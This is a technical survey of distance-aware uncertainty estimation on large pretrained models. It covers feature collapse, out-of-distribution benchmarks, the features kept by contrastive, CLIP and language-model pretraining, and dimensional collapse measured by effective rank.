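# Distance-aware uncertainty on large pretrained models

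## Distance-aware uncertainty, feature collapse and pretrained backbones

A classifier assigns every input to one of its training classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. One trained on cats, airplanes and trucks will label a photograph of a dog as one of those three. Where wrong answers can do harm, as in medical diagnosis or automated driving, the people who deploy the classifier want each answer to come with an uncertainty score that rises when the input is unfamiliar. The system can then withhold the prediction and pass the input to an expert. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) have this use in mind in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. One proposal for the score, called distance awareness, is that uncertainty should grow as an input moves away from the training data.

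Much of the work on this property adds constraints to a network while it trains from scratch. Many classifiers now start instead from a large network pretrained on broad data, and such a network may already have the property without these constraints.

### Why softmax confidence falls short

Any classifier already provides a confidence score, but that score can rise far from the training data, where it should fall. The final layer produces one number per class, the logit f_k(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, e^{f_k(x)} / Σ_r e^{f_r(x)}. The largest probability is the network's confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this can happen in ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise. Such a network divides the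 input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top logit and the others grows roughly in proportion to α. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. Ten times farther out, the gap is about 20 and the confidence is within a few billionths of 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, a common correction, only makes this happen farther out, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will still accept inputs that are far enough away.

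The theorem does not apply directly to photographs because, as Hein and colleagues point out, pixel values have an upper limit, so an image cannot be scaled forever. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for overconfidence that does apply to images. An ordinary output layer computes confidence from the distance between an input and the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie. An input on the cat side and far from that surface gets a confident "cat", however far it is from every cat in the training set.

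Softmax probabilities also mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more training data would not remove, as with a handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8, which has no certain label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The model's uncertainty about the dog photograph should be epistemic, but a softmax layer has no separate output for that.

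### What distance awareness requires

Liu and colleagues ask what a classifier should predict far from its data if the true label there could be anything. They treat the problem as a game against the worst case and show that the best prediction is a mixture:

p(y|x) = P(x is familiar) · p_learned(y|x) + P(x is unfamiliar) · 1/K,

where K is the number of classes. Suppose the learned part gives 0.97 for "cat" and the chance that the image is familiar is 0.1. The mixture then gives 0.1 · 0.97 + 0.9 · 1/3, or about 0.40. The rule is deliberately cautious. Liu and colleagues concede that a pickup truck, shown to a model with a truck class, deserves something better than a uniform guess.

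The mixture needs an estimate of how familiar x is, which distance to the training data can provide. By their definition, a model is distance aware if some summary of its prediction, such as entropy or variance, equals v(d(x, training data)), where v is a monotonic function and d is the average distance from x to the training inputs. Taken literally, this average can make an empty region count as more familiar than the training data. For example, if three tight clusters of equal size sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10, a point in the empty middle has an average distance of about 5.8, while a training point at a corner has one of about 6.7. Practical heads avoid this by giving nearby training points most of the weight, or by measuring the distance to the closest class.

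The distance has to reflect meaningful differences between inputs. For sentences, Liu and colleagues want it to depend on meaning rather than the number of edited words. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a poor measure for images, since a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel.

Epistemic uncertainty can also be low for inputs far from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that epistemic uncertainty, usually defined as uncertainty over a model's parameters, shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of cats, airplanes and trucks, it would vanish even though the model had never seen a dog. This objection is sound for scores that depend only on the parameters, but weaker for a Gaussian process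 (GP), whose variance returns to its starting value away from the training points, however many there are. The GP's variance will be high for a dog only if the dog is far from the training points in the space where the GP measures distance.

### Backbone, head and feature collapse

That space is usually inside the network. The backbone h turns an input x into a feature vector h(x), and a head uses this vector to produce a prediction, an uncertainty score or both. Distance awareness therefore requires the head's output to reflect distances between feature vectors, and the backbone to arrange those vectors so that their distances correspond to meaningful differences between inputs.

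Several kinds of head meet the first requirement. *probly* (2026) describes one that fits a Gaussian to each class's training features and measures epistemic uncertainty by how improbable a new feature vector is under the fitted Gaussians. A GP head uses its variance to measure epistemic uncertainty.

The second demand is harder to meet. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Fur, ears and legs are enough to separate cats from vehicles, and the task doesn't reward learning features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' feature vectors fell among those of the cats. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse, in which the backbone maps clearly different inputs, familiar and novel, to the same or nearly the same feature vector.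 No head can then tell the two animals apart, because it receives the same features for both.

Accurate classification often calls for feature collapse. The same paper gives a toy problem with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both usually near zero, in which the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂. Whether it should raise an alarm at the input (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ measures. It surely should if x₂ is a medical reading, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training labels cannot determine which case holds, so a requirement for sensitivity has to be based on something other than the labels.

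One way to state the demand is the bi-Lipschitz condition. For constants 0 < a < b and any two inputs x and x',

a·d(x, x') ≤ ||h(x) − h(x')|| ≤ b·d(x, x').

With a = 0.5 and b = 2, inputs at distance 4 must have features between 2 and 8 apart. The lower bound rules out collapse, since different inputs can never share a feature vector. The upper bound ensures that a trivial change to the input, such as faint pixel noise, cannot move the features far. An upper bound alone would not prevent collapse, because a backbone that maps every input to one point satisfies it for any b.

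In a network trained from scratch, SNGP (Liu et al.) limits how far the learned part of each layer can stretch distances and adds the layer's input back to its output. Together, these keep distinct inputs apart. The final layer is a Gaussian process (GP). DUE (van Amersfoort et al., 2021) combines the same constraint with a different GP approximation, which summarizes the training set by a small number of learned reference points.

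Neither method preserves distances exactly, and Liu and colleagues call exact preservation impossible and probably undesirable. A backbone compresses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, so it must lose some information. In practice, it can preserve distances only roughly, for the inputs and differences that matter.

### Pretraining as a substitute

Pretraining means training a network on a large, broad dataset before anyone chooses the task it will be used for. The data may be labelled photographs, images with captions (as for CLIP), images alone (as for DINOv2) or plain text. The downstream user can then freeze the backbone, keeping its weights fixed and fitting only a head to the task's data, or fine-tune it, which updates the backbone's weights as well.

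This suggests that varied pretraining would force a backbone's features to keep many distinctions that the downstream task doesn't need, so a user would only have to add a distance-aware head. For example, a backbone trained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, including dozens of dog breeds, could not do so if it mapped dogs onto cats. Li and colleagues agree that more varied data lead to more features that can tell novel inputs from familiar ones, but they find that scale does not eliminate errors. The hypothesis can fail at three points.

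Pretraining may lose the distinction, because it is itself a task, and whatever does not help with it can collapse as the dog did. Li and colleagues test for what they call indistinguishable features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and novel examples, which no real detector could do. If even that classifier fails, they conclude that no score built on the features can succeed. This is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can miss a difference that a curved boundary would detect, but failure is still a bad sign.

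Features can also preserve a difference between inputs but scale it badly. The lower bound a may be above zero yet too small for the head to distinguish the difference from ordinary variation. Rescaling each direction by the spread of the training features, as the Mahalanobis distance does, only partly helps. Suppose there are 768 features, a common number, that vary independently and normally. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input then averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A novel input that lies four standard deviations out along a single direction adds about 16 to that total, which is less than half the total's standard deviation, even though the input would stand out clearly along that direction alone. Li and colleagues call this the problem of irrelevant features, and they argue that which directions matter depends on the novel data, which nobody has in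 advance.

Fine-tuning may also remove information that pretraining supplied. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider downstream data from a single domain, such as X-rays. Since every training image is an X-ray, knowing this does not help predict the disease. They prove that a representation that keeps only the information needed to predict the labels must discard all information about the domain, and they argue that fine-tuning pushes a pretrained backbone in the same direction. The proof assumes a training objective that penalizes every bit of information kept. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such explicit penalty, and Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice, so the theorem does not predict how much domain information a particular model will lose.

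### What counts as novel, and how to measure detection

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) always means outside some reference distribution, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes this in its formal definition. With a pretrained backbone, the reference is the downstream task's data. A dog is OOD for a classifier trained on cats, airplanes and trucks, even if the backbone's pretraining data included a million dogs.

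This changes the detection problem, because the novel input may be something the backbone already represents in detail. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They froze backbones pretrained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and fitted a linear head to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The novel inputs were ImageNet-style photographs of other objects. A backbone pretrained with labels and one pretrained without them (MoCo v2) classified the ten classes about equally well, at 90.7% and 90.4%. Softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from novel ones with an AUROC of 0.96 on the first backbone but only 0.69 on the second. Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to novel images that are scattered through the second backbone's feature space and fall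 inside the decision regions of the ten classes. They propose measuring distances among the features directly, without using the decision boundaries.

AUROC is the chance that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other common measure, FPR95, sets a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and reports the share of novel inputs also accepted, so lower is better. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still accept many novel inputs at that threshold. Suppose 20 familiar inputs have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five novel inputs score 10.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40. There are 100 pairs of one novel and one familiar input. The novel input scoring 10.5 beats 10 familiar inputs, the one scoring 18.5 beats 18, and the other three beat all 20. The novel input therefore scores higher in 88 pairs,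 and the AUROC is 0.88. A threshold just above 19 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, but also two of the five novel ones, so FPR95 is 40%.

Some benchmarks, including OpenOOD v1.5, define FPR95 the other way round. They set the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs and report the percentage of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. In the example, this means catching all five novel inputs, which also flags half of the familiar ones, so FPR95 is 50%.

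Results also depend on how much the novel inputs differ from the training data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of that benchmark, separates near shift, where the classes are new but the kind of image is much the same, from far shift, where the domain changes too. For CIFAR-10, the near sets contain small pictures of other objects, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, textures and scenes. Papers draw the line between near and far differently, so a dataset's name is a safer guide than its label. OpenOOD v1.5 sorts the novel sets for ImageNet by how hard they are to detect and classes iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as far, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, lists it as near.

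The distinction matters for pretrained backbones because the type of shift can change which model does better. On single-domain data, Yang, Kar and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 0.9% for frozen pretrained features when the novel images came from another domain, and 79.7% when they were new classes from the same domain. For a fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, the figures were 38.9% and 61.8%. Averaged over both shifts, the frozen features look somewhat better, at about 40% against 50%, even though they are clearly worse at detecting new classes and far better at detecting a new domain.

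## Which differences between inputs pretrained features keep

A backbone's pretraining loss, the quantity that training reduces, partly determines which differences between inputs its features keep and which they lose. Keeping some differences lowers the loss. For others, removing them may lower it, or keeping them may not help.

### What each objective rewards

Supervised classification trains a network to separate only inputs with different labels, so a backbone trained on ImageNet can give two beagle photos the same features even if the dogs face different ways.

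Contrastive learning needs no labels. Methods such as SimCLR and MoCo make two altered copies, or views, of each image, usually by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The backbone then learns to give views of the same image similar vectors and views of different images dissimilar ones. For a view with vector z, a matching view z⁺ and vectors z₁, z₂ and so on from other images, the usual loss, InfoNCE, is

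L = −log [ e^{sim(z, z⁺)/τ} / ( e^{sim(z, z⁺)/τ} + Σ_i e^{sim(z, z_i)/τ} ) ].

sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A lower temperature τ gives more weight to the wrong images that look most like the right one. The backbone has to discard whatever differs between the two views to raise sim(z, z⁺), while keeping something that distinguishes the image from the others to lower the similarities in the sum.

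DINO uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output on a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The self-distillation loss also rewards discarding whatever the crops and colour changes alter. DINOv2 adds a second task, predicting the teacher's features for hidden patches of the image, which rewards keeping local detail.

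Masked reconstruction hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. Colour, position and background help with that, so keeping them lowers the loss. The network can discard details that don't help predict the hidden parts, such as the exact pattern of grass on a lawn. A large background also contributes more to the loss than a small object, because the loss adds up the error over pixels.

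CLIP uses contrastive learning to train an image encoder and a text encoder to match each image with its own caption among many others. The loss rewards keeping the differences that captions describe. If two photographs would both get the caption "a dog in the snow", the loss does not reward separating them by the direction the dog faces.

Language models such as GPT-2 learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The loss rewards keeping anything that affects the likely continuation, including topic, grammar, tone and names. Unlike the contrastive losses, it has no term that forces the vectors for two versions of a text to match. Two passages with the same likely continuation can still end up with similar vectors at their last token.

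### Augmentations that remove colour or position

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), works out what matching views does to the features. The theory assumes that an invertible function f produces each image from hidden factors, x = f(c, s). The content c is the same in every view, while every part of the style s has some chance of changing. The backbone g minimizes

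E||g(x) − g(x̃)||² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is another view of x, and the entropy H is largest when the features spread evenly over the space available to them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and one feature for each content factor, the best features contain all the information about content and none about style, except what the content itself implies. InfoNCE approaches this loss as the number of other images grows.

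Whether a factor counts as content or style depends only on the augmentations. If training changes the colours, colour is style, and the features may be useless for telling ripe fruit from unripe.

Features that discard style can still predict it when the content implies it, and this also affects novelty detection. In a simulation, the features explained 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when the content partly caused the style. Suppose a backbone is trained with colour changes, and most bananas in its training data are yellow. A classifier could guess "yellow" from the features because they identify a banana. But a blue banana would get the same features as a yellow one, so no head could flag its colour.

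Even for content, the features do not preserve distances. With a single content factor, the proof implies that the best feature is F(c), the share of pretraining images with a value below c, or 1 − F(c). Suppose the factor has a standard normal distribution. The values 0 and 0.1 then have features 0.04 apart, while 3 and 6, which are 30 times farther apart in content, have features only 0.0014 apart. An ideal backbone of this kind therefore maps rare values close together, and novel inputs are likely to have rare values.

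To test the theory on images, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects of seven classes with known positions and hues. They trained a small image network with InfoNCE, then tried to predict each factor from the network's features. The table gives the accuracy for the object's class and R² for the other factors. R² is the share of variation the prediction explains, so 1 is perfect.

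| How the views differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed most information about hue, and crops removed most information about position, as the theory predicts. The rest of the table is harder to explain with this theory. Cropping does not change an object's class, yet training with small crops alone gave a class accuracy of 14%, which is chance level for seven classes. Adding colour distortion raised class accuracy to 100% and made even position fairly predictable, although the crops still shifted the object.

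The background hue probably explains both results. It is easy to compute and stays the same in any crop, so a network can match views by background alone and learn nothing about the object. Colour distortion prevents this by changing the hue between views.

### Easy features that crowd out others

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, call this effect feature suppression and measure it in controlled experiments. In one, they placed two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 by 20 pixels, while the other ranged from that size up to 80 by 80. They trained a network on these images with SimCLR, then fitted a linear classifier to its features to recognize single digits.

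When both digits were small, the classifier recognized 98.7% of small digits. When the second digit measured 80 by 80, accuracy on small digits fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% from an untrained network, while accuracy on large digits was 99.4%. A lower temperature raised accuracy on the small digits to 39.9%. A network trained with labels still reached 99.0% on them, so the small digits were learnable.

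Another experiment added a random number to each image as extra channels, identical in both views. A few bits ruined the features for recognizing digits, and Chen and colleagues saw the same damage on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the batch size or the contrastive loss did not prevent it. The network only has to pick the matching view out of a batch, and in a batch of 1,024 images, about one other image on average shares the same ten-bit number. Using the picture as well can then improve the loss very little. Each additional bit would require doubling the batch size to give the network the same incentive to use the picture.

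Methods that don't use negative images may have the same weakness. In a preliminary run, the random bits also damaged BYOL, which, like DINO, trains a network to match a running average of itself. They had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The random bits alone are not enough to reconstruct a digit, so learning its shape still lowers the loss. This suggests that masked reconstruction may also resist suppression, although the experiment used a different kind of autoencoder and very simple images.

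*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that suppression can occur even at the lowest possible loss, so these failures need not come from poor optimization. The proof assumes that each image has several independent features, such as colour and shape, and that the number of comparison images is unlimited. For any one of these features, an encoder that discards it and another that keeps it can both reach the lowest loss.

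This result differs from the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, under which the best encoder keeps all of the content, because the two make different assumptions about the output space. In the proof by Robinson and colleagues, the output has the same dimension as a single feature, so colour alone can fill it evenly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the output one dimension for every content factor, so filling it evenly requires all of them. Natural photographs probably vary in more ways than the output can represent; in the ImageNet experiments of Chen and colleagues, the loss acted on 128 numbers per image. The more pessimistic result of Robinson and colleagues therefore seems closer to practice.

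A network with a lower loss can still be worse at representing some features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks on artificial images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures. The networks with lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Making the comparisons harder, with a lower temperature or more similar wrong images, improved shape and texture but made colour worse. In *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), by contrast, SimCLR and MoCo v2 kept colour and texture on images of this kind but did poorly on shape. It is therefore hard to predict from the method's name alone which differences a backbone will lose.

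Robinson and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, they slightly reduce the similarity of the matching view and raise that of the other images, which weakens whatever feature the network currently relies on. This improved the recognition of colour, shape and texture together. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. But accuracy measures how well the features separate known classes, so it is weak evidence of whether they keep distinctions that the classes don't need.

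### Image pairs that CLIP places together

Experiments with artificial digits and added bits can show that suppression is possible, but not that it affects the backbones people use. *Eyes Wide Shut?*, by Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), looks for it in CLIP by searching ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The paper calls these CLIP-blind pairs. For unit vectors, the thresholds correspond to distances below 0.32 and above 0.89.

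The pairs often differ in obvious ways, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Tong and colleagues selected 150 pairs and wrote two simple questions about each. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers also tested models that combine an image encoder with a language model, counting a pair as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

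They sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and colour, and tested ten CLIP-style models on matching pairs of images to pairs of short descriptions. The original CLIP (ViT-L-14) got 19.3% of pairs right. SigLIP, which uses a modified matching loss, got 37.8%, and the best model, DFN ViT-H-14, got 39.3%. A model with five billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the original, got 33.3%. Larger models and more data clearly helped only with colour and the state of objects. On orientation, no model got more than 26.7%, about the same as guessing.

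The search looked only for pairs that CLIP merges and DINOv2 separates. DINOv2 could also merge pairs that CLIP separates, so the result does not establish that DINOv2 keeps more differences overall. The two thresholds are also not directly comparable, because unrelated images can have high cosine similarities in one model and low ones in another. The errors on simple questions are better evidence that CLIP loses something important, but they do not show where the loss occurs.

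Li, Koh and Du (2024) found in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* that much of the missing detail is still in the encoder. They used pairs of photographs that differ almost only in an object's position, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. CLIP matched both images to the right captions in 1.9% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5, which feeds the output of the same frozen CLIP encoder to a language model, did so in 93.2%.

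CLIP's score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, but its accuracy on single images was 49.0%. A model that cannot tell the two photographs apart will choose the same caption for both. It then gets exactly one image right in every pair, so it scores 50% on images and 0% on pairs.

The encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and 576 vectors for its patches. CLIP compares only the summary vector with the text, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors. When Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector, it scored 8.7% on left-right pairs, compared with 68.9% when they trained it the same way with all the patch vectors. The patch vectors therefore contain the dog's position, which is hardly usable in the summary vector, if it is there at all.

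A distance-aware head usually receives a single vector per image. If that is CLIP's summary vector, two images can get nearly the same vector even though the encoder's patch vectors distinguish them. Averaging the patch vectors may not fix this, since an average discards their order. Li, Koh and Du fine-tuned CLIP to use averaged patch vectors, and it was correct on only 9.7% of left-right pairs. Adding information about each patch's position raised this to 22.3%, which is still below chance.

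The same group converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that gives one vector for an image and a question. It was correct on 95.1% of left-right pairs when the prompt contained the question, and on 0.0% when the prompt only asked for a representation of the image. A single vector can evidently hold the detail when the prompt specifies which detail matters, but a novelty detector has no such question to put in the prompt.

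Later studies suggest that image features are not the only source of wrong answers in vision-language models. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that traces some perceptual errors to the language model even when the image features are adequate. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) changed the visual evidence in optical illusions and found that many models still gave the same answer. It lists entangled image features, low resolution and a tendency to repeat familiar answers among the likely causes. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of feature collapse unless a test on the features themselves confirms the collapse.

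Measurements show that CLIP's vectors lose some differences between inputs. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that an image's vector moves away from the vectors for the names of its objects as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, the image is about as close to those names as random noise is. This would be a problem for any novelty score that compares an image with class names. *Neural Encoding for Image Recall* (2024) found that CLIP separates photographs of scenes and objects from images of textures, but groups the textures together. A head built on CLIP might easily detect a picture of fabric among pictures of animals but miss an unfamiliar weave among familiar ones.

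These results are for particular encoders, and the figures for SigLIP and DINOv2 may not apply to their successors, which are trained differently. SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and masked prediction to SigLIP's matching loss, and DINOv3 learns patch features differently from DINOv2.

### Language models and injectivity

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the type that predicts the next token, is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives every prompt a different vector at the last token. This seems to rule out feature collapse.

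The proof considers two different prompts, s and s', and the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights θ:

D(θ) = ||r(s; θ) − r(s'; θ)||².

If the network uses smooth activations such as GELU, D is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that separates the prompts, so D is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights therefore make the vectors equal with probability zero. They also show that a gradient descent step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so the result still holds after training. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once.

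They checked the claim on 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, which gives about 5 billion pairs. They counted vectors less than 0.000001 apart as a collision and found none in any model. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They could also reconstruct prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the vectors that GPT-2 Small produced at every position.

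The guarantee depends on the inputs being token sequences. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accepts that language models are invertible when their inputs are restricted to language, but points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, because several of their components can map different vectors to the same output.

Injectivity requires only that different inputs map to different vectors, while the bi-Lipschitz condition requires those vectors to be at least a·d(x, x') apart. If two prompts with very different meanings have vectors a millionth apart, the map can still be injective, but a head would treat them as the same input. Because the number of prompts is finite, an injective model satisfies the lower bound for some a above zero, but the theorem gives no value for a, which could be far too small to help.

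In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two of the 100,000 texts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. These figures don't show whether the model preserves meaningful distances. The closest texts may have been almost identical, in which case their vectors should be close, and whether 0.620 is large depends on how far apart vectors typically are. A useful test would compare the distances between vectors with the differences in meaning between their texts, such as "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe".

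Exact reconstruction of an input from its features doesn't show that a density or GP head can use the differences those features keep. The reconstruction algorithm has the model's weights and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, so it can use tiny differences between vectors. Its guarantee holds only if any noise is smaller than half the gap between the closest candidates. A density or GP head has to work with the ordinary variation among training inputs, which may be much larger than that gap.

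The theorem also holds before training, so a transformer with random weights is almost surely injective even though it has learned nothing about language. Injectivity therefore cannot explain why a pretrained backbone would recognize unfamiliar text better than an untrained one.

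## Dimensional collapse in self-supervised pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining is prone to dimensional collapse, in which a backbone gives every input a different vector but places almost all of those vectors along a few directions of the feature space. A loss that only rewards matching views can be minimized by outputting the same vector for every input, and the usual measures to prevent this often leave part of the space empty.

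### Three kinds of collapse

In dimensional collapse, features occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space available to them. This differs from complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector, and from feature collapse, in which novel and familiar inputs merge. The literature does not always use these names consistently. For example, *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) uses "feature collapse" for features that agree across views but contain too little information for later tasks.

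Dimensional collapse can occur without feature collapse. Suppose a backbone has 128 features, but only the first ever changes. It is near 1 for cats, near 5 for airplanes and near 9 for trucks. If dogs have a value of 3, a head can detect them easily, because no training input is near 3. Feature collapse can also occur without dimensional collapse. Another backbone might spread the three training classes evenly over all 128 directions but give every dog the same vector as some cat, so no head can detect the dogs.

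### Why contrastive training loses directions

Contrastive training can leave some directions of the output space unused, even though its loss pushes different images apart. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional output vectors. Some of the matrix's singular values, which are the variances along its main directions, had dropped to zero. The paper gives two causes and derives both for linear networks.

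One cause is strong augmentation. Let the network be a single matrix, z = Wx, and let the augmentation add random noise to x. With InfoNCE based on squared distances and very small training steps, the weights change at the rate

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁).

Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and Σ₁ is a weighted covariance of the differences between two views of the same image. If Σ₀ − Σ₁ stays fixed, which is a simplification because the weighting depends on W, the solution is

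W(t) = W(0) · e^{(Σ₀ − Σ₁)t}.

Along an axis where Σ₀ is 1 and Σ₁ is 2, the exponent is −t, so by t = 5 the network has shrunk the axis to less than 1% of its original length. If Σ₁, the augmentation variance, were 0.5, the network would have stretched the axis about 12-fold. Shrinking an axis lowers the loss when views of one image differ along it more than separate images do. Strong colour distortion is likely to have this effect on colour, which fits the loss of hue in von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments with rendered objects.

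Deep networks lose directions even when the augmentation is weak. Add a second matrix, so that z = W₂W₁x. Each matrix stretches certain directions by certain factors, its singular values. Jing and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, training aligns the two matrices, so that each direction leaving the first matrix feeds exactly one direction of the second. The stretch factors a and b of such a pair then grow as

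da/dt = c·a·b² and db/dt = c·b·a²,

where c is the amount by which image variance exceeds augmentation variance along that direction. In a single matrix, every direction with the same c would grow by the same percentage. With two matrices, the percentage depends on how large the factors already are, so weak directions fall behind.

For example, suppose c = 1 for two directions. One starts with a = b = 0.5 and the other with a = b = 0.1, so the network initially stretches them by 0.25 and 0.01. At t = 1.9, it stretches them by 5 and 0.0104. The strong direction has grown 20-fold and the weak one by 4%, whereas a single matrix would have multiplied both by 6.7. If the inputs vary equally along the two directions, the ratio of their output variances rises from 625 to about 230,000.

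Jing and colleagues describe the result as low rank whether it comes from strong augmentation or from the interaction between layers. Strong augmentation shrinks the variance along a direction towards zero for as long as training continues. The interaction between layers does less damage, because it only makes the variance grow more slowly than in other directions, and some heads can still use a direction with small variance.

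### Features before the projector

SimCLR passes the backbone's features through a projector, or projection head, and applies its loss to the output, which is usually called the embedding. The projector is a small network that is discarded after pretraining.

When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, the 2,048 features of its ResNet-50 backbone collapsed without a projector but not with one. A linear classifier on these features reached 51.5% accuracy on ImageNet without a projector, 61.1% with a linear projector and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also shows that, for several methods, the projector's output collapses to varying degrees but the backbone's features do not.

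A low-rank projector ignores many directions of the backbone's features, so the loss cannot shrink those directions directly. Experiments by Jing and colleagues support this explanation. A fixed low-rank projector gave 62.3%, slightly more than a trained linear one. An orthogonal projector, which rotates the features but drops none, gave 52.2%, hardly better than no projector. Applying the loss to only a fixed part of the feature vector gave 62.7%. Jing and colleagues concede that their theory does not fully explain why nonlinear projectors, the usual kind, work. Still, a distance-aware head should normally use the backbone's features rather than the embedding.

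### Measuring effective rank

The ordinary rank of a feature matrix counts its nonzero singular values, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the strongest one. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use a smoother measure, the effective rank. Divide each singular value σ_k by the sum of all of them to get shares p_k, then compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k).

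The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) have an entropy of log 2, so the effective rank is 2. Shares of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of about 0.168, so the effective rank is 1.18, although the ordinary rank is 4. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) calls the second case soft collapse. Multiplying all features by a constant does not change the effective rank.

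Some papers apply the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which for centred features are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring makes the large values more dominant, so the effective rank in the second example drops to 1.003. Effective ranks from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO. They measured the effective rank of each network's embeddings on ImageNet and the accuracy of a linear classifier on its backbone features. Within a method, a higher rank generally went with higher accuracy, on ImageNet and on other datasets. But a high rank was not sufficient for the best accuracy, since the best VICReg network on a dataset of car models was not the one with the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues also advise against comparing ranks across methods.

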